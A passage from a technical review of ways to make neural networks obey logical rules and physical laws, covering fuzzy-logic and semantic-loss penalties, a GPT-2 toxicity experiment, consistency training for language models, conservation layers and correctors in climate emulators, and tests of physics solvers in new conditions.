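| Łukasiewicz: 1 − min(1 − d + a, 1) | 0.5 | +1, −1 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Gödel: 0 if d ≤ a, otherwise 1 − a | 0.6 | 0, −1 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| DL2: max(d − 0.5, 0) × max(0.5 − a, 0) | 0.04 | +0.1, −0.4 | 0 | 0, 0 |

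At the first pair of values, all four penalties raise "animal", but the Gödel penalty never lowers "dog". If the picture shows a toy that the network misclassified as a dog, the Gödel penalty trains the network to label the toy an animal as well. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) argues that correcting the premise is often better. At the second pair, only semantic loss still has a gradient. The others treat the rule as satisfied, although sampling the two labels independently would produce a dog that is not an animal 18% of the time. The same paper finds that a family of fuzzy implications, including both in the table, gives no gradient on at least half of all possible pairs of values.

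Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, tested many such operators and concluded that some of the best known are "highly unsuitable" for training. The combinations that improved most over ordinary supervised training did not obey the usual laws of logic.

A vanishing gradient also makes violations harder to find. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with DL2, four fuzzy logics, a temporal logic and a new logic of their own. The rule had to hold for an image and every small alteration of it. They checked this with an attack, which followed the gradient of the penalty to search for an altered image that broke the rule, and with a formal verifier, which tried to prove that no such image existed.

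One rule required a clothing item's correct label to outscore every footwear label, and vice versa. For networks trained with DL2, the attack found no violation for 99.8% of the test images, but the verifier could prove the rule for only 31.0% and ran out of time on another 36.6%. The new logic keeps a gradient even where the rule already holds, and for networks trained with it, the verifier proved the rule for 87.2%. On a harder rule about which faces of a die can be visible together, it proved the rule for only 14.7% with the new logic, compared with 6.2% for a network trained without any rule, and the results varied widely between runs. Flinkow and colleagues describe their experiments as purely demonstrative, but a developer who tests a logical penalty only with attacks built on the same penalty may greatly overestimate how well the rule holds.

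### Rules about text written token by token

Language models break the independence assumption. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. Finding the probability that a certain token appears in tenth place would mean considering every possible run of nine tokens before it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10^42 such runs. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023) point out in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* that this dependence makes it #P-hard to compute the probability of satisfying even a rule about a single token, however simple the rule's circuit.

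Their pseudo-semantic loss estimates the probability of the rule only in the neighbourhood of a text that the model has just written:

1. The model writes a sample text.
2. At each position, the software swaps in every other possible token, leaves the rest of the text alone and asks the model for the probability of each altered text.
3. It rescales these figures at each position so that they add up to 1. The result is the probability of each token given all the others, including those that come later.
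4. It treats the positions as independent, computes the probability of the rule with a circuit as before and takes the negative logarithm.

Suppose the sample has three tokens and the rule forbids a list of swear words. If the probabilities of a forbidden word at the three positions are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.01, the rule holds with probability 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.873 and the loss is 0.136. This loss applies even if the sample contains no swear words, because it penalises the model for nearby texts it might have written instead.

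The approximation is accurate near the sample but covers few of the other texts that the model could write. Ahmed and colleagues measured its spread with entropy, which is higher when probability is divided among more possibilities. GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, had an entropy of 80.9 bits, against 35.1 for the approximation. Near the sample, the two distributions differed by 4.8 bits on average. The samples change during training, so the penalty applies to different texts over time, but it has no effect on texts far from every sample.

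The penalty modestly improved a network that filled in Sudoku grids cell by cell. The network solved 28.2% of the grids with the penalty and 22.4% without it.

### A test on toxic text

Ahmed and colleagues also used the penalty to make GPT-2 less toxic, so their experiment directly tests whether a logical rule reduces harmful output. The rule forbids any word from a list of profanity, slurs and swear words. They added the penalty to an existing method, SGEAT, which fine-tunes GPT-2 on those of its own outputs that a toxicity classifier scores below 0.5. Each model then continued almost 100,000 opening phrases, some toxic and some not, 25 times each. Perspective API, an online classifier, scored the continuations. The table shows the percentage of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation.

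| Model | All openings | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.1% | 67.3% | 24.9% |
| SGEAT | 14.1% | 35.7% | 8.0% |
| SGEAT with penalty | 9.8% | 20.1% | 6.9% |
| GPT-2, listed words blocked | 27.9% | 57.9% | 19.6% |
| SGEAT, listed words blocked | 10.7% | 27.1% | 6.2% |
| SGEAT with penalty, listed words blocked | 9.2% | 18.7% | 6.6% |

The fair comparison is between SGEAT with and without the penalty, which lowered the figure from 14.1% to 9.8%. Fine-tuning on clean text had already lowered it from 34.1% to 14.1%, more than four-fifths of the total improvement. The penalty helped most with toxic openings.

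In the last three rows, the software also set the probability of every listed word to zero as the model generated text, which is a hard constraint. Blocking the words did little to reduce GPT-2's toxicity, because much of the text the classifier counts as toxic doesn't contain them. For toxic openings, the penalty without blocking (20.1%) did better than SGEAT with blocking (27.1%). This suggests that training against the words also discouraged some toxic text that contains none of them. For non-toxic openings, blocking did slightly better than the penalty.

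Fluency fell slightly. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 25.9 for GPT-2 to 28.7 for SGEAT and 28.1 for SGEAT with the penalty.

This is good evidence that a crude rule can reduce one kind of harmful text, and that the effect can extend a little beyond the rule itself. But the rule concerns words, and the measure largely does too. Politely worded instructions for poisoning someone would obey the rule. Ahmed and colleagues also did not fine-tune the model on bad examples, so the experiment does not show whether such a penalty would stop a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples from becoming harmful more generally.

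### Rules about what a model accepts as true

A rule can also link a model's answers to different questions. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) fine-tuned models, which they called LoCo-LMs, on facts and implications. To apply the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal", they asked the model "Is a daffodil a flower?" and "Is a daffodil mortal?" separately and measured the probability of "yes" for each. Ordinary semantic loss is enough here because the method uses two short questions instead of a long text.

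The implication alone is a weak constraint, because the model can satisfy it by answering "no" when asked whether a daffodil is a flower. Calanzone and colleagues therefore combine it with known facts. If the probability of "yes" is 0.9 for the first question and 0.6 for the second, the implication holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64. Once the rule also includes the fact that a daffodil is a flower, both answers must be "yes", which has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The loss is then −log 0.9 − log 0.6, which is the cross-entropy for two questions labelled "yes". In effect, the fact and the rule together provide a label for the second question without manual annotation.

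The main experiment used Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, and BeliefBank, a collection of facts. The training set had 1,072 facts about 7 entities, and the test set had 12,636 facts about 85 entities. In an earlier version of the work, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) count 796 training facts that serve as premises and 276 that appear only as conclusions. One set-up trained the model only on the premises, while the others used a random share of all the facts.

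The table gives two scores for the test entities. Factuality is the F1 score against the known answers. Self-consistency is the share of implications the model satisfies, out of those whose premise it predicts to be true.

| Training facts | Factuality, plain fine-tuning | Factuality, LoCo-LM | Self-consistency, plain fine-tuning | Self-consistency, LoCo-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises only | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
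| 5% of all facts | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 10% of all facts | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The first row makes the benefit look larger than it is, because about 90% of the statements in the data are false and plain fine-tuning on the premises taught the model to answer "false" to nearly everything. Macaw-Large scored 0.81 on factuality and 0.83 on self-consistency before any fine-tuning, and an external logic solver that corrected its answers raised both to 0.91. The scores of 0.96 and 0.99 are still clear improvements on these figures.

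Plain fine-tuning caught up once the training data included conclusions. With a 10% sample it was slightly ahead on factuality, and with a 75% sample it was ahead on factuality and level on self-consistency. The 75% sample contains about 804 facts, roughly as many as the 796 premises. So the rules helped when the conclusions had no labels, but training without them on about the same number of labelled facts, spread over premises and conclusions, worked just as well.

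Calanzone and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B, a larger model from Meta, with different sets of rules. Training with known facts and implications raised its factuality from 0.27 to 0.98. But the share of statements for which it gave opposite answers to the statement and its negation fell from 0.34 to 0.01, a drop the researchers noticed only because they had tested for it. Adding the negation rule raised that share to 0.82 but lowered factuality to 0.75.

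They describe fluency as unharmed, which is generous, since perplexity rose from 52 to 62 with the combined rules. (Plain fine-tuning more than doubled it, to 117, and scored only 0.21 on factuality. That is so far below its result on Macaw-Large that the comparison on Llama-2 deserves little weight.)

Training on six broad classes, such as "dog" and "car", also raised the model's factuality on 432 new, more specific entities from 0.21 to 0.72. Calanzone and colleagues attribute such transfer to the similarity between the training and test entities, so this result is a mild test of the method in unfamiliar conditions. The method also assumes that the rules are true, and the researchers warn that someone could use it to train a model on false ones. Even when the rules are true, a model may satisfy them while attaching the wrong meaning to their terms.

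Larger models still need these rules. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested twelve models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with up to 14 billion parameters, before they were trained as chatbots. They counted how often each model satisfied a rule with a higher probability than chance. For rules about negation, the figure was between 16% and 23%. For implications, it fell as the models grew, from 80% in the smallest Gemma model to 45% in the largest. The larger models tended to give the specific fact ("a golden retriever is a dog") a higher probability than its broader consequence ("a golden retriever is a mammal").

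These figures need care because the probability of a word is not the probability that a statement is true. The word "airplane" is acceptable after "A computer is not an", but one small model gave it a probability of only 0.0055 because many other words fit too. Richardson and colleagues correct for the number of plausible alternatives, which raises the figure to 0.58. They report that their findings hold across several settings of this correction.

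They also doubt that logical penalties could replace ordinary next-word training. In their framework, next-word training is a semantic loss whose rule is that every word must match the text. Only one combination of words satisfies that rule, whereas an implication between two statements allows three of the four combinations of true and false, so the model learns much less from it. They suggest using logical rules to find the examples a model most needs to learn from, but they have not yet trained models this way at scale.

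## Choosing between a penalty, a built-in constraint and a corrected output

A penalty does not guarantee that a network will follow a rule, either during training or in use, as *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) notes. Engineers who need a guarantee can instead build the rule into the network or correct its output afterwards to fit the rule.

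### How the methods differ

In the earlier energy example, the network answered 60 and 38 where the total should be 100, and a built-in constraint returned 60 and 40. A corrector adjusts both numbers, either by multiplying each by 100/98, which gives 61.2 and 38.8, or by adding 1 to each, which gives 61 and 39. The second method is called a projection because it returns the nearest pair that adds up to 100. *DAE-HardNet* (2025) divides hard constraints in much the same way, into "predict-and-complete" and projection methods.

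Penalties are the most flexible option. They need only a smooth measure of how badly an output breaks the rule, and they add no computation after training.

A built-in constraint has no weight to tune and holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. But the designer has to find a structure that enforces the rule, and the structure depends on the rule. *Reliability-Aware Hard-Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Learning* (2026) uses a simple one for boundary conditions:

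u = h + m·v

Here v is the network's output, h is any function with the required boundary values, and m is a function that equals zero on the boundary. For a rod held at 0 degrees at x = 0 and 100 degrees at x = 1, h could be 100x and m could be x(1 − x). The network can then return any value without changing the temperature at the ends.

The same paper makes an output periodic by transforming the inputs. In the convection example, the designer would feed the network sin(x) and cos(x) instead of x, so the output would always match at the two ends of the ring. Writing the output as sin(x) + t·v would also fix the starting wave. This would rule out the answer that is zero everywhere, but not the function that dies away by t = 0.05, because the convection law would still be a penalty.

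Designers can build some conservation laws into a network by computing its output from derivatives. *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) mentions networks whose output is always a flow without sources or sinks. In two dimensions, the network can predict a single function ψ, and the designer takes its slope in y as the velocity along x and minus its slope in x as the velocity along y. The net outflow at any point is then ψ_yx − ψ_xy, which is zero for every smooth ψ.

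Correctors are the easiest to add to an existing model because they need only its output. This is why they are common in weather and climate emulators.

### The conservation layer

When the conservation laws are linear equations, predict-and-complete has a standard form. If there are p outputs and n independent equations, the network predicts p − n of the outputs and a final layer solves the equations for the rest. In the cloud emulator described earlier, the network predicts 214 of 218. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, describe how the layer fills in the other four for a column of air divided into 30 levels:

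1. The sunlight absorbed at the surface is the net sunlight entering at the top minus the amount absorbed by the 30 levels.
2. The infrared radiation leaving the surface follows from the amount leaving the top and the infrared heating or cooling of the levels.
3. The change in water vapour at the lowest level is evaporation minus precipitation, minus the changes in water elsewhere in the column.
4. The heating of the lowest level is whatever balances the energy budget, given the results of the first three steps.

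The layer has no adjustable parameters, but the loss compares all 218 outputs with the right answers. Its gradient therefore passes back through the four equations, and the network also learns from errors in the filled-in outputs.

A simpler method is to train on the 214 outputs alone and fill in the other four afterwards. Beucler and colleagues compared this method with the layer using five pairs of networks. Total error differed by less than 3%, but the layer gave more accurate values for the filled-in heating and moistening outputs in nine of ten comparisons. In one pair, the squared error in moistening was 44 with the layer and 240 without it.

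Even with the layer, the filled-in outputs tend to be the least accurate, because each one combines the errors of every other term in its equation. The error in surface sunlight is the error at the top minus the sum of the errors at 30 levels. If all 31 errors were independent and equally large, the filled-in error would be √31, or about 5.6, times as large as each one. When Beucler and colleagues moved the filled-in heating and moistening to different heights, the extra error moved with them. Counting these outputs twice in the loss largely removed the problem and only slightly reduced total accuracy. Counting them 20 times raised the total squared error to about 240, compared with roughly 150 to 160 for similar networks without the extra weight.

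The method also works for nonlinear laws if the designer can redefine the variables to make the equations linear. Inequalities are harder to enforce, because the designer can force the 214 predicted outputs to be positive but not the four calculated from the equations. In the energy example, a prediction of 110 for the air would leave −10 for the ground.

### Accuracy in the training climate and a warmer one

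The 2019 study by Beucler and colleagues compared penalties with the conservation layer on three months of simulated climate. All the neural networks had five hidden layers of 512 units. The light penalty gave the conservation laws 1% of the weight in the loss, and the heavy one 50%. The researchers tested every network in the climate it had learned from and in one with a surface 4 degrees warmer.

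The table shows the mean squared error in each climate and the typical violation, which is the square root of the mean squared residual, in watts per square metre.

| Model | Error, training climate | Error, 4 degrees warmer | Violation, training climate | Violation, 4 degrees warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 295 | 747 | 5.3 | 16 |
| Unconstrained network | 156 | 633 | 21 | about 550 |
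| Light penalty | 154 | 471 | 11 | about 45 |
| Heavy penalty | 177 | 496 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Conservation layer | 169 | 567 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

In the warmer climate, the constraints reduced the error by between 10% and 26%, which is useful, but the best network's error was still about three times as large as in the climate it was trained on. The network that satisfied the laws exactly improved the least. The heavy penalty produced smaller violations than the light one but larger errors in both climates, so the size of the violation is a poor guide to accuracy.

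The violations matter in themselves because, even in the training climate, the heavy penalty left one of the same order as carbon dioxide's warming influence. Only the conservation layer kept violations well below that level.

The reported standard deviations are about 1,000 in the training climate and between 5,000 and 8,000 in the warmer one, far larger than the differences between networks. They describe how much the error varies between atmospheric samples, so an average over many samples can still be precise. But they also mean that a small share of samples with very large errors strongly affects the averages. The paper does not report results from repeated training with different random starts, which would show how much of the ranking was due to chance.

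The 2021 study suggests that some of the layer's deficit was due to tuning. With a full year of training data and a systematic search for good settings, the errors in the training climate were 149 without constraints, 151 with a penalty and 152 with the layer. The layer's deficit had shrunk from 13 to 3, and the light penalty's small lead had disappeared. Both kinds of constraint improved predictions of the combined heating and moistening term in the energy equation, but not of each of its parts or of precipitation. Beucler and colleagues also became more cautious about new climates, writing that obeying conservation laws does not guarantee good results far outside the training data. The layer's main benefit is therefore that it ensures the conservation laws are obeyed, with little loss of accuracy.

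### A corrector that hid a failing model

Early evidence for correctors was encouraging. Sha, Schreck and colleagues added correctors for dry air, moisture and energy to the AI weather model FuXi in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (2025). Precipitation forecasts improved the most, with a 5–7% gain in skill, which they attribute to the moisture corrector reducing excess drizzle.

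Three of the same researchers later reported a failure of their own. In *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026) describe fine-tuning CAMulator, which imitates a conventional model of the global atmosphere in six-hour steps. Their corrector multiplied the predicted rainfall everywhere by a single factor:

r = (evaporation − increase in atmospheric water) / predicted rainfall

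All three quantities are global totals, so the corrected rainfall always balances the water budget. A perfect prediction has r = 1 and needs no correction. For CAMulator's training data, the average correction was 0.024%, although it varied by about 2% from step to step.

The researchers calculated the loss after the correction. Over 18 epochs, or passes through the training data, every corrected output balanced the budget to within rounding error, but the correction needed grew from 2.4% to 24.1%. The network's raw global rainfall went from 4.0% to 19.8% too low, while the corrected figure improved from 1.7% to 0.5% too low. Anyone checking only the corrected output would have concluded that training was going well.

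A small example shows why the loss did not prevent this. Suppose that the network predicts 2, 3 and 5 units of rain in three regions, and that the budget requires 12. The total is 10, so r = 1.2 and the corrected values are 2.4, 3.6 and 6. If the network instead predicts 4, 6 and 10, the total doubles to 20, r halves to 0.6, and the corrected values are again 2.4, 3.6 and 6. In general, for raw rainfall P, a required total Q and any positive number α,

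C(αP) = Q × αP / total(αP) = Q × P / total(P) = C(P)

The loss uses only C(P), so its gradient is zero in the direction that scales all rainfall up or down. The loss therefore does not correct the total when other influences change it.

This explains why the total could drift but not why it fell, and Chapman and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They suggest that rainfall shares parameters with other outputs that the loss does constrain, and that squared error tends to favour predicting too little rain when the timing or location of heavy rain is uncertain. They ruled out several other explanations. The training data balanced, a second run drifted even further, and more precise arithmetic changed the correction by only tenths of a percent. The mass and energy corrections stayed near 0.01%, so the model had not become generally unstable.

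To repair the network, they calculated the loss on the raw prediction and added a penalty of 0.1 × (r − 1)². They kept the corrector for the final output. The necessary correction fell from 24% to below 1% within one epoch and stayed near zero for the next 64.

Because this remedy made two changes at once, they tested each separately in four short runs from a common starting point.

| Loss calculated on | No penalty | Penalty on the raw imbalance |
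|---|---|---|
| Corrected output | 60–70% at its worst | 0.5% |
| Raw prediction | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The figures are the corrections needed, averaged over training steps except in the failed run, where raw rainfall fell to about 40% below the correct total. Either change alone prevented the drift. Each setting had only one run of four epochs, so the results do not show which of the three successful settings is best. Chapman and colleagues prefer using the raw prediction in the loss because this constrains total rainfall directly, without depending on the weight of a penalty.

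Their evidence comes from one emulator and one corrector. They did not show that the corrected forecasts got worse, or measure the forecast skill of the raw output after the repair. Correction could still be risky because a single global factor cannot fix rain that falls in the wrong places, and in a long simulation each corrected state becomes the input to the next step. Nobody has tested whether a model remains stable when it needs large corrections at every step.

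### What a corrector hides from the loss

Chapman and colleagues turn their diagnosis into a general test. If v is a small change to the raw prediction and J is the matrix of derivatives of the corrected output with respect to the raw one, the loss cannot detect the change when

J·v = 0

Before training, the designer should find every such v and check whether it changes something physically meaningful. If it does, another term in the loss has to constrain v.

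The energy example shows that projection has this weakness too. Raw answers of 60 and 38 become 61 and 39, and so do raw answers of 70 and 48, so errors in the raw total do not affect the loss. The conservation layer passes the test because its network predicts only the 60, and any change to that number changes the output that the loss compares with the data.

A balanced budget after correction is not evidence that the network's own output balances. Chapman and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the raw residual, the size of the correction, and the accuracy of both the raw and corrected outputs. They point out that ACE2, a climate emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, applies the same rainfall corrector before computing its loss, and that its published checks come after the correction. These checks would not reveal a drift in the raw output, though Chapman and colleagues do not claim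 there was one.

A corrector can also spread an error from one variable to another. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, tested a version of ACE2 by suddenly quadrupling the carbon dioxide. Rainfall fell by almost 1 millimetre a day, roughly ten times the drop in the conventional model that the emulator imitates. The emulator had made the atmosphere gain water far too quickly while evaporation rose only modestly. The corrector then reduced the rainfall to balance the water budget, which spread the error in atmospheric water to the rain.

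Clark and colleagues then trained new models with and without an energy corrector, and with and without simulations in which carbon dioxide varied independently of sea temperature. Without the new simulations, the energy corrector slowed the emulator's unrealistically fast warming but did not fix it. With the new simulations, the emulator followed the conventional model closely and roughly conserved energy, even without the energy corrector. The simulations supplied the missing information about how carbon dioxide and sea temperature act separately, which a global energy total does not contain.

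### Guaranteeing a logical rule

Logical rules can also be built into a network as constraints. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) describes a final layer that gives every forbidden combination of labels a probability of zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. In the earlier example with the labels dog, cat and horse, the permitted combinations had a total probability of 0.582. Dividing each one's probability by this total gives 0.866 for dog, 0.093 for cat and 0.041 for horse. "Dog and cat" and "none of them" now each have a probability of zero.

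Semantic loss uses the same total, so both methods can share one compiled circuit, but only the layer still uses the circuit when the network makes a prediction. The layer can also represent dependencies between labels.

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* compares the two methods on 18 tasks. The table shows results for six of them with rules written by experts. The layer satisfied the rule every time. F1 is the accuracy score described earlier.

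| Task | Rule satisfied, no rule in training | Rule satisfied, penalty | F1, no rule | F1, penalty | F1, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns of shapes | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Sudoku | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Sushi preferences | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Road scenes | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
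| Routes on game maps | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The penalty worked well for sushi preferences but had little effect on the patterns of shapes. The researchers repeated the training with equivalent rules written by language models. On the two hardest tasks, rule satisfaction ranged from 0.21 to 0.42 across all correct versions of the rules. A penalty with these results is not good enough if a single violation is unacceptable.

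The guarantee did not always improve accuracy. For the photographs, F1 fell from 0.52 without a rule to 0.35 with the layer, and for Sudoku the penalty did better than the layer. The two methods use different final stages, so the guarantee may not explain all of the difference.

### When the rule is wrong

The comparison changes if the rule is wrong. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* tests this using rules that language models wrote from brief descriptions. Of the 40 usable rules in the tests of the layer, 22 were exactly right. The next table shows results for four of the wrong ones. "True rule satisfied" refers to the experts' rule, not the faulty one used in training.

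| Task and fault | Measure | No rule | Penalty | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, second version: far too strict | True rule satisfied | 0.66 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| | F1 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Photographs in 10 classes: far too permissive | True rule satisfied | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| | F1 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Road scenes: both faults | True rule satisfied | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| | F1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
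| A task called chx: both faults | True rule satisfied | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| | F1 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

The strict rule allowed only 2% of the valid combinations. With the layer, the network could not give most of the correct answers, however clear the evidence was. The permissive rule allowed about 19 times too many combinations but did little harm, because the network learned from the labels that most of the extra ones were unlikely. (The layer's F1 of 0.80 was no lower than with a correct rule written by a language model.)

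On road scenes, the layer enforced a faulty rule, and no prediction satisfied the true one. A check against the faulty rule would have shown perfect compliance. The penalty did less damage because the labels could partly offset it. But the penalty is not always safer. On chx, its predictions satisfied the true rule only 2% of the time, compared with 65% for the layer. The researchers explain that when a rule forbids answers that appear in the training data, the two parts of the loss conflict, and the compromise may satisfy neither the rule nor the labels.

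Physical constraints can be wrong in the same way, usually because someone has applied a law to the wrong system. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a system that exchanges heat or liquid with its surroundings. Its energy or mass is not constant, so the constraint should be a balance equation that includes what enters and leaves. Even a balance equation may not match the data exactly. The conventional model that Clark and colleagues trained their emulator to imitate gains 1.13 watts per square metre that its energy budget does not account for. They added this amount to their corrector because a strict energy balance would have forced the emulator to deviate from its training data.

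Engineers can catch many of these mistakes before training by applying the rule to the training data. They can compute the average residual for a physical law, as both climate teams did, or count the labelled examples that break a logical rule. A rule that is too strict will usually reject some correct labels. A rule that is too permissive will pass this check, but this was the least harmful kind of mistake in these tests.

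## Measuring whether physical constraints help in new conditions

A network can obey a correct law exactly and still predict badly, as the cloud emulator with the conservation layer did in a warmer climate. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether enforcing a law improves predictions in new conditions, and the result depends heavily on what they compare the constrained network with.

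### Designing a fair test

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 articles that claimed machine learning had beaten a standard numerical method, and judged that 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. They recommend comparing the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and choosing a conventional solver that is efficient for the equation being solved.

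Their survey is mainly about speed, but tests of accuracy in new conditions need similar care. Researchers should define the new conditions before training and keep data from them out of every design decision. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) followed a version of this rule in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*. They ranked their candidate methods by how well each carried over from a cold climate to one 4 degrees warmer, then tested the ranking in a climate 8 degrees warmer.

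The baseline should be an unconstrained network of the same size, tuned as much as the constrained one. A very simple model, such as linear regression, is also worth including because it sometimes beats both. The comparison should also include a conventional solver. If that solver supplies the reference answers, the constrained network is useful only if it is faster. Most new methods combine several changes, so researchers need to remove them one at a time to find out which ones matter.

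A study of a simulated electricity grid shows what happens when some of these parts are missing. In *Limitations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Cestero Portu, Delle Femine and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the grid's next state, including its voltages and battery charge. The training objective contained only physical rules and no measured data. Despite the paper's title, the results favour the physics-informed network. The table compares the network's mean squared errors with those of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on states from the whole possible range and on states that two automatic controllers had visited.

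| Model | Training states | Error, whole range | Error, controllers' states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed network | Whole range | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| XGBoost | Whole range | 0.53 | 6.5 |
| XGBoost | Controllers' states | 92.9 | 0.28 |

The physics-informed network was the only one that did well on both tests. But its collocation points covered the whole range, so neither test took it outside its training conditions. The only model in the table that had to extrapolate was the XGBoost model trained on the controllers' states, and it failed. The comparison also has no ordinary neural network, so some of the physics-informed network's advantage over XGBoost could come from using a network instead of decision trees rather than from the physical rules.

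### Solving the law again in each new case

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers* (Wei, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most favourable results for physical knowledge in conditions that differ from training. Its method, NOVA, applies the equation again to each new case instead of relying on what the network learned of the law in training.

They train most of the network on solved examples and then freeze it. The frozen layers turn the current state of the system into a set of patterns f₁, f₂ and so on, and the last layer adds these up with adjustable weights:

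u = θ₁·f₁ + θ₂·f₂ + …

For a new case, the software substitutes this sum into the equation and into the new initial and boundary conditions, then finds the weights that leave the smallest residual. If the law is linear, the residual has the form Aθ − b, and a standard formula gives the best weights in one step:

θ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀb

The small number λ discourages very large weights and keeps the calculation stable. For a nonlinear law, the software repeats the calculation several times, using the previous answer each time to fill in the nonlinear terms. It then moves to the next time step and solves for the weights again.

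A cooling cup of coffee shows why this needs no new data. Suppose the coffee is 100 degrees warmer than the room, and the difference u shrinks at a rate of k·u. The frozen layers supply only a constant and a straight line, so u = θ₁ + θ₂·t. The starting temperature fixes θ₁ at 100. If k = 0.5 and the time step is 0.1, the law at the end of the step requires

θ₂ + 0.5 × (100 + 0.1·θ₂) = 0

This gives θ₂ = −47.6 and a temperature difference of 95.2 degrees, close to the exact value of 95.1. If k changes to 2, the same two patterns give 83.3 degrees, compared with an exact value of 81.9. The calculation in this small example is identical to the backward Euler method, a textbook numerical solver. NOVA is much more elaborate, but it also resembles a conventional solver, with building blocks that come from a neural network.

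Wei and colleagues also searched for a good network design by trying 200 variants of the U-Net, a common design for image-like data, and scoring each one after the step that applies the law. For two of their test equations, the baseline was a U-Net without physics. It got a search of the same size and 500 epochs of final training, compared with NOVA's five, which makes the comparison reasonably fair.

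For a third pair of equations, which describe two chemicals that spread and react, the published baselines were another U-Net and a Fourier neural operator (a neural operator learns to map a whole starting pattern or setting to a solution). NOVA and both baselines learned from 900 random starting patterns, and the shifted test used regular geometric patterns.

| Model | Error, random starts | Error, geometric starts | Relative error, random starts | Relative error, geometric starts |
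|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOVA | 0.0029 | 0.0046 | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Fourier neural operator | 0.0081 | 0.79 | 12% | 310% |
| U-Net | 0.061 | 0.35 | 84% | 99% |

NOVA's error rose only slightly, and its relative error fell. The geometric patterns were unfamiliar but apparently no harder for a method that solves the equation. The Fourier neural operator is the most informative comparison because it was accurate on random starts but failed badly on the geometric patterns. Beating the U-Net means much less, because it did little better than predicting zero even on random starts.

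Wei and colleagues report improvements of 5 to 150 times over data-driven models across their shifted tests. The smallest gain was for fluid flow through small channels, where they trained on 45 layouts with one to three inlets and tested on layouts with four. NOVA's error more than doubled, from 0.044 to 0.095, but the baseline's was 0.51. For heat flow with new heat sources, the gains ranged from 32 to 173 times, although one new source raised NOVA's error tenfold, from 0.003 to 0.03.

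To find out what produced the gains on the chemical equations, they removed the design search and the law step separately.

| Version | Error, random starts | Error, geometric starts |
|---|---|---|
| Full NOVA | 0.0029 | 0.0046 |
| Design with the lowest training loss, law applied | 0.021 | 0.0092 |
| NOVA's design, data only | 0.052 | 0.31 |
| Design with the lowest training loss, data only | 0.025 | 0.39 |

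On the geometric patterns, choosing a worse design doubled the error, while leaving out the law step made it 67 times as large. Accuracy under the shift therefore depended far more on the law step than on the design. The design mattered more on random starts, where the worse one increased the error sevenfold.

Wei and colleagues also used NOVA's predictions to guide a generator of fluid chips towards layouts that need less pressure. When checked with a conventional solver, the ten guided designs had a pressure drop about 15% lower on average than unguided ones. Guidance from the data-driven U-Net gave no significant improvement.

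All the baselines in these tests are neural networks, and the shifted tests include no other physics-informed model. The tests also lack a timed comparison with an efficient conventional solver at the same accuracy, which matters because NOVA works so much like a solver.

### Predicting beyond the collocation points

An ordinary physics-informed network is penalised for violating the physical law only during training. Its parameters then stay fixed when it is given a new case, and the penalty has no direct effect outside the region that the collocation points covered.

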